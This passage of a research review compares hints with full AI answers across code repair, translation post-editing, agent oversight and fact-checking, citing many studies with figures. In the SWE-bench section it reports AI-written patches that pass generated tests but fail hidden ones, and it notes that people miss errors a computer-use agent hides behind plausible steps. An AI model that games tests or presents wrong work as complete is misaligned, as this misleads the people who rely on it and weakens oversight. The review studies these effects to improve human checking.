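Older repair tools fell on both sides of these thresholds. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 1,988 patches from one tool that passed their tests, of which only 83 (about 4%) were correct. Eladawy and colleagues report that developers at Facebook judged 48% of the patches from a tool called SapFix correct, and still modified half of those by hand.

A filter can raise the share of correct patches before anyone sees them. In another set that Wu and colleagues describe, 29 of 139 patches (21%) were correct. A program that compared how the code ran before and after each patch removed 62 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones, raising the share to 38%. The same program wrongly rejected 8% of a separate set of patches written by developers. Such mistakes matter less if the person still gets a hint whenever the filter withholds an answer.

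Most suggested patches now come from large language models, often working as agents that explore the code, write tests and revise their changes. Researchers usually evaluate these patches on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 problems that people have checked, also accept some wrong patches.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) examined what happens when a model's patch only has to pass tests generated by another AI tool. Of the 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the generated tests, 50 (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the figure was 33%. When the models could revise their patches against the generated tests, more patches passed, but Wu and colleagues note that the share of those that failed the hidden tests also rose, to about 26% for Claude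 3.7 Sonnet and 36% for GPT-4o.

The hidden tests also miss some faulty patches. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Wu and colleagues strengthened the benchmark's tests and report that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained logic errors and another 35 were incomplete, typically because they handled the main case but missed an unusual one.

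Stricter tests can also reject good patches. For 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests initially required a detail specific to the official solution, and the researchers revised or removed them before the main count. In a separate audit of 877 passing patches, 260 behaved differently from the official solution on at least one input. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand, classified 22 as wrong and 4 as right, and could not decide about the other 51.

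Maintainers, who look after a project and decide which changes to accept, apply a broader standard. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without saying who or what had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

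If these rates carry over to everyday work, patches from recent models are right often enough to produce more correct fixes than hints do. It is much less clear that they are right often enough when silent failures do a lot of damage, because the estimates run from about 50% to 80% and the higher thresholds fall within that range. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and stronger models are now available. But the thresholds come from people who worked with older patches. If wrong patches from newer models are harder to recognise, *w* will be lower and the thresholds higher.

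### Reviewers and the cost of checking

At Meta, a colleague must review each change before it enters the shared code. The reviewer comments on problems and the author fixes them, so a comment often works as a hint. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads the reviewer's comment and writes a patch for the author. Before Meta introduced the system widely, the team ran two randomised trials in late 2024 to check that it did not slow reviews.

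In the first trial, changes spent 5.5% longer in review when the system showed its patches to reviewers as well as authors. Reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at a change according to the table of results, though the paper's text gives 5.5%. Engineers said they felt obliged to read and vet each AI patch before approving a change. In the second trial, the system still showed authors the patches but collapsed them for reviewers, who could open them if interested. The slowdown nearly disappeared, with no significant increase on any measure of time. Authors continued to apply about a fifth of the patches they saw.

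The trials did not measure how many bugs got through, so they can't show whether the extra checking was worthwhile. They do show that a full answer can create work for someone who doesn't need it, since the reviewers had already found and explained the problem and the author was going to fix it. The share of patches that authors applied rose to 29% with a model that Meta had trained on its own code reviews. That share doesn't measure how many patches were correct, because authors may reject good patches or rewrite them so heavily that the system no longer recognises them.

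People also judge patches by features other than correctness. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real security flaws. Both patches passed the relevant tests. Participants preferred patches that made clear how they removed the flaw, kept the program's existing behaviour and looked easy to install.

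After each choice between two patches, the researchers told participants that a human had written one and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. Most people ignored the labels, but some switched to the patch labeled as human, and a few admitted the bias. The labels contained no information about which patch was better, so they could not have improved people's choices. Because everyone saw two full answers, the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with a hint.

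Language models can write hints too, with mixed results so far. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested two AI-written versions of Python's error messages, a kind of named check. One was short and practical, and the other explained more. People liked the new messages better but did not reliably fix more bugs or fix them faster. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert reviewers given AI-written code reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

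### Making wrong fixes fail visibly

If silent failures are the main danger of a full answer, a stricter check after the repair could make the answer safer. Huang and colleagues tried an unusually strict check by having 25 programmers work on nine faulty programs with a *prover*, software that uses mathematics to establish whether code meets a written specification. A prover rejects a fix that works only for a few test inputs. Fifteen programmers had only the prover and its messages, which identified the requirement the code might violate. The other ten could also ask an AI model, GPT-4o mini, for help.

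The programmers with the AI model solved fewer tasks and submitted more incorrect solutions. On the two hardest tasks, the model typically proposed a plausible fix, the prover rejected it, and the programmer asked the model for another, sometimes several times, without coming to understand the bug. The prover exposed errors that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, but people still lost time on the wrong answers. Programmers with little experience, however, did better with the model than without it. The groups were too small for a proper statistical comparison, and the model, GPT-4o mini, was small even at the time.

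Ordinary projects rarely have a specification precise enough for a prover. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan to measure silent failures, which are fixes that pass the visible tests but leave the security flaw in place. They will detect these with hidden security tests that run only after a programmer submits a fix. They predict that programmers with an AI assistant will produce more silent failures. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, however, there were two silent failures in 16 submissions without the assistant and none in 16 with it. The difference is far too small to be significant, and the main experiment, planned for 60 participants, is meant to settle the question.

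## Translation and computer agents: marking where an error may be

The location hints in the debugging experiments were always right, but tools that look for errors in translated text sometimes mark correct words and sometimes miss errors. Translators doing *post-editing* (correcting machine output) also normally read every sentence, so a hint saves them little searching unless they trust it enough to skim the rest.

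In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested such hints with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts that an open-source model had translated. In the main task, 24 of the translators corrected the same texts, with three per language in each of four conditions. One group saw the plain translation, and the other three saw suspect words highlighted without suggested replacements. The remaining 18 either helped create one set of highlights or judged the results.

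### Three sources of highlights

The first set of highlights came from XCOMET, an error detector trained on translations in which people had marked the errors, so it predicts which words a person would mark.

The second set used the translation model's own uncertainty. The model writes text piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. The researchers ran it ten times, each time with different random parts switched off, and highlighted the words whose probability varied most. This method needs no examples of errors, but it can highlight a correct word that has a good synonym and miss a wrong word that the model consistently rates as probable. *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty about individual passages of AI-written text, warns that methods based on consistency give the lowest uncertainty to false claims that the model repeats every time.

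For the third set, three other professionals per language first corrected the texts. A passage that two of them changed was highlighted as a minor error, and one that all three changed as a major error. Sarti and colleagues treat these human markings as the best a location hint could be.

### Speed, edits and quality

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster, and differences between individual translators affected speed more than the highlighting condition did. All the translators also edited a few texts without highlights afterwards. Compared with their speed on those texts, two-thirds of the translators who had used highlights were slower with them on medical texts, and two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase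 in a post.

Italian translators edited more with highlights (12–16% of the text, compared with 5% without them), while Dutch translators edited less (9–11%, compared with 14%). The researchers suspect a cultural difference, but with only three translators per condition in each language, a few people's habits could produce the same pattern.

The reviewers' overall quality scores differed little between conditions, but their counts of the errors left in a sample of 148 short passages varied more.

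| Highlights | Errors left, Italian (major) | Errors left, Dutch (major) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation before correction | 150 (55) | 134 (39) |
| None | 98 (19) | 101 (24) |
| Trained detector | 99 (28) | 134 (30) |
| Model uncertainty | 119 (42) | 84 (18) |
| Human markings | 44 (6) | 120 (32) |

Human markings appear to work very well in Italian but worse than no markings in Dutch. Highlights based on model uncertainty ranked last among the Italian conditions and first among the Dutch ones. It is hard to conclude much from these counts, except that very good highlights may sometimes help a lot.

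Highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as a deleted "not" or swapped numbers. Translators fixed 44% of these errors without highlights and 60–63% with highlights. The kind of highlight made almost no difference, although highlights based on model uncertainty covered all 13 errors and the other two kinds covered less than about two-thirds. Highlights may have made people more careful in general. For example, translators who saw human-made highlights fixed one wrong acronym more than half the time, even though it wasn't highlighted, while nobody without highlights fixed it.

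### Why human markings did only modestly better

One reason is that professionals disagree about what needs changing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single translator's edits scored only 0.53 for Italian and 0.55 for Dutch against the consensus of all three. The automatic methods used for the highlights scored between 0.16 and 0.31. So the human markings were much better than the automatic ones, but would still have looked wrong to many translators much of the time.

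The translators who saw the human markings left most of the marked text alone. They changed 37% of the marked characters in Italian and 26% in Dutch, compared with 20–28% for the automatic highlights. Counting characters somewhat exaggerates how much the translators disagreed with the markings, because a correction may alter only part of a marked word. For example, changing the Italian *traduttore* to the feminine *traduttrice* alters only the ending.

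Highlights also leave most of the work to the translator, who still has to work out what is wrong, find better wording, and read everything else. One translator called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Only one of the six translators whose highlights were made by people found that they made editing faster. Most translators thought the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would have missed, which conflicts with the result for the planted errors.

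### False marks and missed errors

The quality of location hints depends on their *precision*, the share of marks that fall on real errors, and their *recall*, the share of real errors that get a mark. Suppose a translation contains 20 errors and a tool has a recall of 60% and a precision of 40%. The tool marks 12 errors and misses 8. Since those 12 make up 40% of its marks, it makes 30 marks in all, and 18 of them are false. A reviewer who takes 20 seconds to dismiss each false mark wastes six minutes.

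The errors the tool misses matter more if the translator reads unmarked text less carefully, which is a mild form of the omission error. Suppose the translator would correct 14 of the 20 errors without the tool, and with it corrects 90% of the 12 marked errors, or 10.8 on average. To match the 14, the translator must also correct 3.2 of the 8 unmarked errors (40%). A translator who skims the unmarked text and corrects only 20% of its errors makes 12.4 corrections in total, fewer than without the tool.

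If the tool marked more freely, with a recall of 90% and a precision of 30%, it would mark 18 errors and 42 correct passages. The translator would then correct 16.2 of the marked errors, and so do better even without reading anything else. But dismissing the false marks would take 14 minutes, and a translator who learns that seven in ten marks are wrong may stop checking them properly.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, argue that the AI should mark possible errors freely, because removing a false mark is quicker than scanning a whole text for missed errors. They asked professional translators to mark errors without correcting them, and gave some of the translators GPT-4's marks to start with. With them, the time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. The time per marked error fell further, from 71 to 31 seconds, because the AI's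 marks more than tripled the number of errors marked in the final result.

Their experiment also tested whether people neglect unmarked text, by planting errors that the AI left unmarked. Translators who saw the AI's marks found 71% of these errors, and translators who saw no marks found 56%. This is evidence against neglect, although some of the planted errors were glaring, as in the sentence "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never".

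*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of false marks by having professional translators review existing error marks, including some that the researchers had placed on words no previous reviewer had objected to. Reviewers left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 24.8% in English–German ones. One reviewer left 78.8%. In post-editing, the same deference would mean changing correct words because they are highlighted. Yet most reviewers who started from an AI's marks clearly kept reading for other errors. They added roughly two new marks for every one they had received, and their final marks were better than those of people who started from scratch.

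Programmers seem to behave differently from translators. The 29 professional developers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) concentrated on the places that an AI-written review pointed to and searched less elsewhere, which may be why such reviews helped only with minor problems. The difference could be that the translators in the marking experiments had to go through every sentence, while a code reviewer decides where to look. Still, post-editors can also miss unmarked errors. In *QE4PE*, all six translators without highlights fixed one planted error, an addition to the text. The trained detector left that error unmarked, and only half of the translators who saw its highlights fixed it.

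### Checking a computer-use agent

A *computer-use agent* is an AI system that does tasks by operating a web browser and other programs. To check its answer, a person may have to go through a long record of actions and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

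The first study used the standard display of the agent Magentic-UI, which lists every step along with summaries. Participants failed to correct small errors that changed the result. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

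The second study tested three summaries of the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking, because several said they had accepted a wrong answer when the agent's process seemed reasonable, and an overview of the steps encourages that reasoning.

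The third study compared the standard display with an improved list of requirements and assumptions, linked to the relevant places in the record. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red X meant that something contradicted the requirement. A red X is a named check. An assumption, such as which breed of dog the user had in mind, works more like a location hint because it points to a decision that may be wrong.

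When participants correctly rejected an answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the list and 271 with the standard display. Their judgments were right 77.1% of the time with the list (37 of 48) and 72.9% with the standard display (35 of 48). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgments with the list were about answers that were right.

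People who missed an error were also more confident with the list, with an average rating of 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 for the standard display. With 12 participants, all these differences are uncertain, but the way the list was made may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark, whereas a highlighting tool that misses an error just leaves it unmarked. The result therefore provides little evidence about lists whose check marks come from an independent test of each requirement.

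### The layout of displayed reasoning

An AI model can also show its reasoning so that people can look for the faulty step themselves. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six layouts of GPT-5's reasoning in a study with 50 participants. They planted one error in some of the solutions and asked participants to find the wrong step.

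With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located the error 95.5% of the time and saw errors in 7.7% of correct solutions. When the layout stated a plan and then carried it out, they located the error 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct solutions. More participants preferred the plan layout (26%) than the plain steps (22%). When the layout broke the problem into smaller questions, they located the error 90.5% of the time but raised the most false alarms (20.8%). The comparison isn't quite even, because the factual questions had planted errors in only two of the six layouts. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six layouts, some with the error and some without, and people checking a real answer couldn't compare versions this way.

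Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, seem to have found the opposite. Their 125 participants checked solutions to school maths problems, and those with plain text did worst, detecting 73.5% of errors. Participants using one of three interactive displays, which used colour to link each number to its place in the problem, detected between 80.6% and 85.6% and were slightly faster. But these displays made the same reasoning easier to trace, while Lim and colleagues' layouts came from different instructions to the model and so contained different reasoning. Structure probably helps when it makes the evidence for each step easier to find, and may not help otherwise.

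### Imprecise hints or hints as such

The disappointing results of highlighting could mean that current tools mark the wrong words, or that marking words doesn't help much. The best evidence for the first explanation comes from *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Thirty programmers corrected AI-written code with no highlights, with highlights on the pieces the model had given the lowest probability, and with highlights on the pieces other programmers had changed when fixing the same code. Both kinds of highlights covered almost the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters).

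The uncertainty highlights brought no benefit and often fell on correct code, such as the word that begins a function. Programmers finished in an average of 8.6 minutes with highlights based on other people's edits, 9.6 with uncertainty highlights and 9.3 with none. Their code passed 50%, 30% and 38% of the tests, respectively, but this difference was not statistically significant. A real tool would struggle to match the edit-based highlights, since the researchers built them from people's solutions to the same tasks. In one task, the only highlight fell on a surplus zero. Deleting it made every test pass but left the program wrong in one unusual case, so even a hint that marks a precise location can lead to an error that goes unnoticed.

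Marking possible errors also helped people using AI search. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had people choose between cars using an AI search tool that got some facts wrong. Colour-coding the doubtful facts made people substantially more likely to spot the wrong ones and improved their choices. This is about the easiest case for a location hint, because anyone can look up a single doubtful number. *HoT* (2025) cites an experiment by Ramírez and others in which good highlights helped people classify texts faster, but poor ones reduced accuracy.

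*QE4PE* offers some support for the second explanation. In Dutch, translators left more errors with the best available highlights than with none. All three highlighting methods marked four planted errors, all serious, in both languages. Averaged across the published rates for these four errors, the share that translators fixed was about 80% with any of the three kinds of highlight and 63% without. Correctly placed highlights therefore helped, but translators still left about a fifth of the marked errors uncorrected, even with the English original beside the translation.

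Imprecision explains more of the evidence, particularly the contrast between two equally large sets of highlights in the same code. These experiments can't show whether a perfect highlighter would be as good as a full answer, because none of them gave anyone a corrected word or line to compare with the highlights. Sarti and colleagues propose combining highlights with suggested edits, partly so that translators can see why a passage is marked. Testing this combination would also show how many of the remaining errors a full answer removes, and how many new ones it adds when the suggestion is wrong.

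## Fact-checking: showing evidence or giving the verdict

Fact-checking software produces both evidence and a verdict, and researchers can show people either one. So fact-checking experiments, unlike the highlighting experiments, can compare a hint with an answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) varied how much of a single AI fact-checker's output people saw.

The verdict "inaccurate" is the full answer for someone who has to label a sentence as accurate or inaccurate, but only a hint for an editor who has to rewrite a false sentence, because it doesn't supply the true fact. Most of the experiments below used a labelling task, so they measure how often people label sentences correctly, not how well they repair them. Guessing would get about half of these labels right, so an accuracy of 60% is only about 10 percentage points better than chance.

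### Ten versions of one fact-check

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The assistant was a version of Gemini trained to check a sentence in five steps. It split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so with two possible verdicts the score could not fall below 50%.

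The assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for crowd workers who could search the web but had no assistant. The assistant alone therefore did better on most sentences, and the researchers concentrated on the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on only 60.5% of those.

They then ran ten versions of the task with separate groups of about 72 crowd workers each. One group had no assistant. One saw only the assistant's search results, and another also saw the selected quotes, or "evidence". Six groups saw different combinations of the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence, and those that saw the reasoning also saw the evidence. The last group saw two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a single-round debate. The researchers warned everyone with an assistant that it could be wrong.

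### Right verdicts and wrong verdicts

Only the evidence display raised average accuracy significantly. Accuracy was also significantly higher with it than with a verdict and confidence score, but not significantly higher than with evidence, reasoning and a verdict together. Accuracy differed greatly between sentences on which the assistant was right and those on which it was wrong, which the averages do not show.

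| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The figure of 45% follows from the other two in its row and the assistant's accuracy of 60.5%. With reasoning and a verdict, raters gained about 15 percentage points when the assistant was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Weighted by how often the assistant was right or wrong, these changes become a gain of 8.9 points and a loss of 6.5, for a net gain of only 2.4. The display therefore had a large benefit and a large harm, which nearly cancel in the average.

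Evidence alone gave a smaller benefit (8 points), but it did no harm when the assistant was wrong. The rise in those cases, from 61.5% to 64.0%, was not significant.

Raters who followed a wrong verdict had the same kind of evidence available as raters who saw no verdict, so the harm came from adding the assistant's verdict. Some of the students Manzey and colleagues tested had also discounted readings that contradicted the aid.

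It is less clear which part of the conclusion lowered accuracy. Adding a confidence score to the full display made little difference. Accuracy was 84% when the assistant was right and still significantly below the unaided level when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no evidence also lowered accuracy significantly. Neither a bare verdict nor reasoning without a verdict did, but the largest of these non-significant drops was almost the same size as the drop for a verdict with a confidence score, so the experiment doesn't show that a bare verdict is harmless.

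The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but this did not significantly raise overall accuracy. Raters who saw reasoning and a verdict still did much worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Higher pay had helped in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, possibly because anyone can solve a maze with enough effort, while extra effort may not settle a factual question.

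Seeing both sides of the argument did not significantly help or harm raters. Their average accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups. Raters may have ignored the two fact-checks, which were twice as long as any other display. The assistant had also not been trained to argue for both verdicts.

A longer debate may work better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people read debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, in which two copies of an AI model made three short arguments each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while a single AI arguing for one side did not improve it. The researchers had arranged for about half of the readers to start with a mistaken belief, which left plenty of room to improve. No readers saw evidence without arguments, so the experiment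 doesn't show whether debate works better than evidence alone.

### Passages or explanations

An earlier experiment found much the same trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs a search program could find, and a third saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs.

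Average accuracy was 73% with passages and 74% with explanations, compared with 59% for the claims alone. People took about 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages. When ChatGPT's verdict was right, people with explanations were right 87% of the time and people with passages 79%. When it was wrong, people with passages were right 54% of the time, but people with explanations were right only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

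*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to checking invoices. Its 162 participants checked answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. Participants had either the full article, three paragraphs that a search program matched to the answer, or an AI-written explanation. The researchers prompted the AI to justify each answer, but its explanations sometimes contradicted wrong ones.

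Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and these differences were not significant. But when shown the explanation, people accepted 86.5% of all answers, compared with only 64.7% when shown the paragraphs. These figures imply that people caught about 41% of the wrong answers with the explanation, 81% with the paragraphs and 74% with the full article.

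The paragraphs helped people catch more errors but also led them to accept fewer correct answers. By the same calculation, people accepted 84% of the correct answers with the paragraphs, 91% with the article and 98% with the explanation. Correct judgments took 46 seconds on average with the article, 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the explanation.

### How reliable a verdict must be to beat evidence

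The debugging section calculated break-even reliability on the assumption that a hint works equally well on every bug. That assumption fails here, because statements that mislead the AI tend to be harder for people too. The calculation therefore has to compare evidence with verdicts separately on each kind of statement. Let *g* be the accuracy people gain from having an explained verdict instead of evidence when the verdict is right, and *l* the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. If a share *p* of verdicts is right, verdicts give higher accuracy when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, or

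*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, *g* is about 7 percentage points and *l* is about 19, so the threshold is about 74%. The other two experiments give similar values.

| Experiment | Accuracy when verdict is right: evidence / explained verdict | Accuracy when verdict is wrong: evidence / explained verdict | Break-even reliability | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
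| Jain and colleagues | 79% / 86% | 64% / 45% | 74% | 60.5% |
| Si and colleagues | 79% / 87% | 54% / 35% | 70% | 78% |
| Irons and colleagues | 84% / 98% | 81% / 41% | 74% | 70% |

For the experiment by Irons and colleagues, "right" refers to the extracted answer, which the explanation usually defended.

The agreement looks closer than the data justify, because none of the three experiments found a significant difference in average accuracy between showing evidence and giving explained verdicts. The thresholds also have the same limits as those for patches, such as treating all mistakes as equally serious.

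Still, all three are well above the 22.5% and 39% calculated for patches. Programmers who had only a hint often could not write a fix, but people with good evidence can often judge a claim correctly themselves. A right verdict therefore adds less than a right patch did, and a wrong verdict does more harm than a wrong patch did because it misleads people who would often have been right without it.

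### In what sense evidence is a hint

Evidence can give a reader almost as much information as a full answer. In a sample fact-check from Jain and colleagues, the question is whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. One quote gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg, and another gives the amount in 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. The reader only has to compare the two numbers to answer the question.

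Most of the 280 sentences were evidently harder. Raters with evidence alone mislabelled about a fifth of the sentences on which the assistant was right, and adding the reasoning and verdict reduced that to 14%. So raters who had the evidence still had some work to do, and software could do part of it better than they could.

Evidence, like a hint, leaves the person to draw the conclusion. If the software finds good sources but misreads them, its verdict passes on the mistake, but the sources are still sound. In Si and colleagues' study, the ten Wikipedia paragraphs contained every sentence needed to settle the claim in 163 of 200 cases. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict on 32 of these and on 12 of the other 37, so nearly three-quarters of its wrong verdicts (32 of 44) came from passages that contained the information needed for the right one.

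People who saw these passages without the verdict avoided ChatGPT's mistakes but often didn't find the answer themselves. They were right on 54% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 49% for people who saw no passages. The ten paragraphs came to almost 1,900 words, and a claim could depend on two sentences in different places. Evidence helped only slightly on the claims where a wrong verdict did the most harm. The rise from 61.5% to 64.0% in the experiment by Jain and colleagues was similarly small.

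Evidence can also mislead people. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* that searching online for information about a false news story could raise belief in it by about 20%, mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people given ten paragraphs of evidence were much less accurate when those paragraphs lacked information they needed. Jain and colleagues' assistant quoted its sources word for word, and a program had checked the quotes, but a set of genuine quotes can still be one-sided.

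Unlike a mistaken location hint on an invoice, an incomplete set of quotes may give the reader no sign that anything is wrong. This matters most when an answer draws on many parts of a text. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants judged lists and summaries most accurately when they had the full article. With only the three paragraphs, they rejected more of these answers, possibly because they couldn't find support for every item.

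### Evidence beside a verdict

One compromise is to show the verdict and the evidence together. Si and colleagues tested this with a group that saw both ChatGPT's explanation and the ten passages. When the explanation was right, the group's accuracy was 87%, the same as with the explanation alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, compared with 35% for the explanation alone and 54% for the passages alone. The improvement over the explanation alone was not significant. Reading both also took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the group lost the speed that is the main advantage of an explanation.

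Links to sources worked somewhat better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult questions after seeing an AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation, links to sources, or both. When the AI was wrong, people were right 21.8% of the time with the answer alone and 31.8% with the answer and links. Adding an explanation to the links lowered this to 23.1%.

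Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the people who chose to check and those who didn't. The researchers had made sure that the links were real and mostly accurate, and they warn that worthless links might make a wrong answer more convincing.

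People check more when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two short documents on the same page as an AI's verdict, and participants could reveal the text with one click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Everyone saw the verdict with a certainty score. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

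Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty. None of these differences was significant, even though explanations led people to read less. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

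Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to the evidence. Their experiment supports this only in part, because people could choose "do more research" instead of giving a label, which let them avoid a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Every group also had both a verdict and evidence, so the experiment can't show the effect of evidence alone.

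In the study's first three trial sessions, people judged whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and often focused on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then added a time limit and asked participants to decide whether to use the verdict, so that they would pay attention to it. Some people apparently don't need a verdict when they have good evidence and enough time, but three sessions are too few to say how many.

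### Effects of practice

Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference when Jain and colleagues ran a later wave with the same pool of crowd workers, who by then had more experience of checking facts. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above the 73.3% that workers had reached with evidence in the earlier wave. The full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%, significantly worse than with no assistant. The full display without the confidence score had no significant effect.

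The researchers attribute the change to practice, but they compared waves of a rater pool rather than following individuals, so it could also reflect weaker raters dropping out. Either way, the result makes sense if evidence mainly helps people who are poor at finding it. All the raters could search the web, and those who had learned to search well had less need for someone else's quotes. A verdict that is right 60.5% of the time is also less useful to a person who is right 74.1% of the time, and more likely to mislead them.

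Practice also makes the experiment's best result harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues combined people and software by *routing*, which means sending each sentence to whichever was likely to do better. They accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from the assistant's 87.7% to 89.3% with unaided raters from the first wave, and to 91.3% with raters who saw evidence.

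But the second group of raters included people who had taken part before, so some of the extra two points may have come from experience. In the later wave, which tested both kinds of raters at about the same time, accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. Routing was clearly useful, but it is uncertain how much the evidence contributed. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gains from routing would probably be a little smaller on new sentences.

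A system could also use routing to choose what kind of help to give. Si and colleagues suggested showing an explanation when it is likely to be right and passages when it is likely to be wrong, which would follow from a break-even reliability of 70–74%. Jain and colleagues varied the display by confidence, but accuracy was no higher than with one display throughout. On sentences where a verdict was reliable enough to help people, the assistant alone was probably still more accurate than people using its verdict.

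Experience with an AI assistant doesn't always improve people's own judgment. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged possible misinformation with and without a persuasive chatbot in sessions over four weeks. The chatbot kept improving their accuracy while they used it, but their accuracy on new items without it declined. The first wave of raters in the fact-checking experiments had worked entirely without an assistant, which may be one reason the pool became more skilled.

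## Judging AI outputs: candidate answers, subtasks and critiques

AI developers pay people to judge their models' outputs, such as whether an answer is correct or whether an agent did something harmful. These judgements are used in training and safety tests, so an error that a rater misses can affect the next model. Because the outputs are getting longer and harder to check, researchers have tried giving raters help from an AI model. Showing raters evidence without a verdict did fairly well in the fact-checking experiments. Three other kinds of help are candidate answers, subtasks and critiques.

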